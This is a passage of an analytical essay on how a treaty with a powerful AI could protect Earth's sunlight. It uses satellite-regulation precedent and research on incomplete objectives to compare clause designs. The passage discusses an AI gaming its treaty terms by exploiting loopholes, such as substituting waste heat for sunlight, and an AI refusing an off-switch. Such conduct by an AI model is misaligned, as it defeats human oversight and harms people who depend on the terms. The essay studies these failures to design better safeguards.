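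The FCC argued that the old limits "categorically restricted an input" and protected geostationary satellites more than they needed. Engineers had calculated the limits in the late 1990s for planned fleets that had not been built. The software that checks compliance assumes an operator always transmits from its worst-placed satellite. One study found that this could keep a fleet's calculated signal up to 1,000 times below the permitted level. Some companies also complained that the process invited "regulatory gamesmanship". The FCC expects the change to let the same satellites carry 100–700 percent more data, and it dismissed warnings about the costs as overstated or speculative.

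The ITU limits still apply in other countries. In 2023 governments declined to put them on the agenda of the 2027 world radio conference and asked only for technical studies, "without any regulatory consequences". The limits, adopted in 2000, may therefore stay in force for decades after the technology they were based on has changed. An agreement with an AI would need an easier way to revise its limits.

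A standard based on results works well for radio because an operator sees at once when its link slows down, and can repeat the test with the other fleet switched off. Ozone and temperature respond over months or years, and inspectors would have to calculate what would have happened without the AI's structures, using models that disagree with one another. The agreement could instead set fixed values for ozone and temperature, but then the AI would also have to answer for the effects of volcanoes and human emissions, and it might take that as permission to control both.

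The clause also lets the AI choose its methods. The AI could damage the ozone layer with one change in the light and then repair it with another, or with chemicals, while the light stayed unnatural. Compliance might be very easy or very hard, depending on whether the AI knew how to do this.

### Six tests

The table applies the sample clauses to changes that a total budget would allow. "Yes" means the clause forbids the change, whether or not today's instruments would detect it.

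| Change | Bands, periods and regions | Weighted doses | Natural baseline | Results on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light replaces UV-C | Yes | Yes, with a curve for ozone production | Yes | Yes, after months or years |
| Gamma-ray pulse destroys a third of the ozone | Yes | Yes, with a curve for nitrogen oxides | Yes, unless the pulse is natural | Yes, after the damage |
| Waste heat replaces 16 W/m² of sunlight | Yes | Yes, with a curve for photosynthesis | Yes | Perhaps at the poles |
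| Sunlight flickers 12 times a second | Yes | Only with a curve for flicker | Yes | No |
| Sunlight of 40 lux covers the night side | Only in the polar night | Yes, through the doses for darkness | Yes | No |
| 1 percent of the north's sunlight moves south | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, after years |

The detailed limits miss most of the night light because they average the power around each latitude belt. The extra light adds only about 0.08 percent to that average, except in winter near the poles, where the whole belt is dark. Separate terms for day and night would fix this but raise the number of terms to 4,320. The weighted doses miss the shift between hemispheres because each dose changes by only 1 percent, though a change that small could be enough to move the tropical rain belt. A tighter tolerance would catch the shift but cause more false alarms.

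The natural baseline does best partly because all six cases depart from natural sunlight. It would do worse in a test that included natural dangers or changes people wanted. Its "yes" for waste heat also depends on instruments that measure the whole sky.

### The theory of incomplete measures

Economists faced a similar problem in employment contracts, where an employer can measure only some parts of a job. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention her case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and work out how pay should depend on measured results when unmeasured results also matter.

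One of their examples is a builder who renovates a house. The builder gives attention $t_1$ to things nobody can measure, such as care over details, and $t_2$ to finishing on time, which the owner can measure. The pay is a fixed fee plus $\alpha$ times the measured result. The model makes three main assumptions:

1. The builder's effort costs depend only on the total, $t_1+t_2$, so attention to one task competes directly with attention to the other.
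2. Up to a certain total, the builder does not mind working and needs no bonus.
3. The job is worthless to the owner if $t_1$ is zero.

If $\alpha$ is positive, the builder puts all their attention into finishing on time, and the job is worthless. If $\alpha$ is negative, the builder neglects the schedule completely. If $\alpha$ is zero, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide their attention as the owner wishes. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the builder is happy to take financial risks.

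When the tasks compete less directly, the best bonus for the measured one is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

This time task 1 is the measured task and task 2 is the unmeasured one. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task makes the other harder, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes harder by itself. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the measurement error. The bonus shrinks, and can become negative, as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable or competes more strongly for effort.

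If people paid an AI for each watt it delivered to Earth, it would have a reason to neglect whatever they didn't measure, such as the light below 200 nm that helps make ozone. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when results are hard to measure, an employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying bonuses. The natural baseline does this by forbidding structures that change the light. But a fixed fee works for the builder only because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. An AI that did not care about Earth at all might not be willing to do any, and then a fixed fee would get no work from it.

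*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that optimises an incomplete goal. People care about $L$ features of the world, and more of each is always better, but limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. The AI's goal includes only $J < L$ of these features. If the AI's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal.

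The lowest possible value may not be terrible, so the main theorem adds conditions under which it is. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or very bad for people, and at least one feature the goal doesn't mention must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off than any given level.

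Their example is a website that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with values of 1, 7, 5 and 5, for a sum of 18. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero. Its own score rises from 8 to 14.1, while the sum people value falls from 18 to 14.1. If the system has to keep diversity and well-being at 5, it sets revenue and engagement to 5 each, and the sum people value rises to 20.

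The last case illustrates one of the paper's two remedies. If the AI leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged, any progress toward its goal also benefits people. For sunlight, that means keeping to the natural baseline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. Sunlight may be easier than most cases, because an AI can leave all its features unchanged by not interfering with the light.

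The other remedy is to let people revise the goal or switch the system off at regular intervals. In the worst case, where the AI destroys a great deal for a tiny gain, people can avoid a loss only by switching it off at once. If the AI wastes nothing, a goal built from the features that people currently care about most is sure to help for a while, until the world has changed too much. The ITU similarly requires satellites to carry a device that stops their transmissions immediately on command. An AI with a swarm around the Sun might not accept such a switch. Revising the terms every few years would also be too late to prevent some damage, such as a large loss of ozone.

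The model needs some adjustment to fit sunlight. An AI that builds a swarm is probably pursuing its own goals, and the agreement restricts how it does so. An unlisted feature of sunlight would then decline only if the AI gained something by supplying less of it. An opening in a shell lets through the whole natural spectrum without using extra resources, so the theorem gives no reason to expect missing ultraviolet there. It does give good reason to expect waste heat in place of sunlight, because the AI gains from that substitution. The model's assumption that more is always better also fails for UV-B, though the feature could instead be defined as closeness to the natural level.

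In a newer paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study goals that score only outcomes. They contrast a robot that acts at random, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal, which could rearrange the world into something people would hate. They assume that pursuing such arbitrary goals nearly always leads to outcomes far worse for people than the world today, and call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between those outcomes and today's world.

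They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed outcome-based goal tends to end below the threshold unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount avoids this and can still produce valuable results. The proof measures information in bits. Specifying a value to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the full list of 2,160 terms contains about 21,600 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. At the same precision, the 240 million cells of the radiation pattern would take 2.4 billion bits, not including any information about forests or rain.

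This result counts against terms about outcomes on Earth, especially if the AI treats them as a goal to maximise. An AI that only has to stay within the limits has less reason to push the world to extremes. The result may not apply to the natural baseline at all, because Marklund and colleagues assume that the goal contains only information the designers supply about their preferences. But a clause can refer to the Sun without the designers having to describe sunlight, since the details can be measured from the Sun itself.

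### Whether the wording matters at all

A hostile AI would ignore any clause, and an AI that cared about people would protect their sunlight without one. If these were the only possible kinds of AI, specifying wavelengths and averaging periods would be unnecessary.

Some AIs might fall in between. One might keep its promises exactly and do nothing more, perhaps because other powerful parties would stop trading with it if it broke its word. What Earth received would then depend on the wording. If this AI promised only 1,361 W/m², it could replace sunlight with waste heat. A promise to leave the solar disc visible and add no other radiation would rule that out. Another AI might care slightly about people but not bother to check the side effects of its construction work. A clause on waste heat would give it a reason to check before anyone was harmed.

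This reply is stronger because a clause preserving natural sunlight requires less than a billionth of the Sun's output and some care with waste heat, which is little to ask of an AI that has any motive to keep its word. If the motive is weak, though, a more demanding clause could be worse, because an AI that would have left an opening in its shell might refuse to guarantee regional temperatures for centuries.

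No clause can make an AI care about humanity, so people who doubt that an AI would care in the right way have no reason to change their minds because of a better annex. Nobody knows how likely the cases in between are, where an AI does care but needs detailed terms. The rough 70 percent estimate for slight motives does not settle this, because it also includes AIs careful enough not to need such terms.

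Careful wording also gives only limited protection against an AI that keeps only to the letter of its promises. If it is much more capable than the agreement's drafters, it will probably find gaps they missed. A long list gives it more places to look. A short, general clause has fewer gaps, but someone has to decide what words such as "redirect" cover, and the AI may argue its case better than anyone on the other side. The agreement could settle doubtful cases in favour of natural sunlight unless people had agreed to the change beforehand.

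Precise terms can at most help people recognise a hostile AI's breach sooner, which is useful only if they still have some way to respond. For example, if the AI dimmed the Sun by 1 percent as a first step, inspectors with an agreed baseline could show it within days, without first arguing over the normal value.
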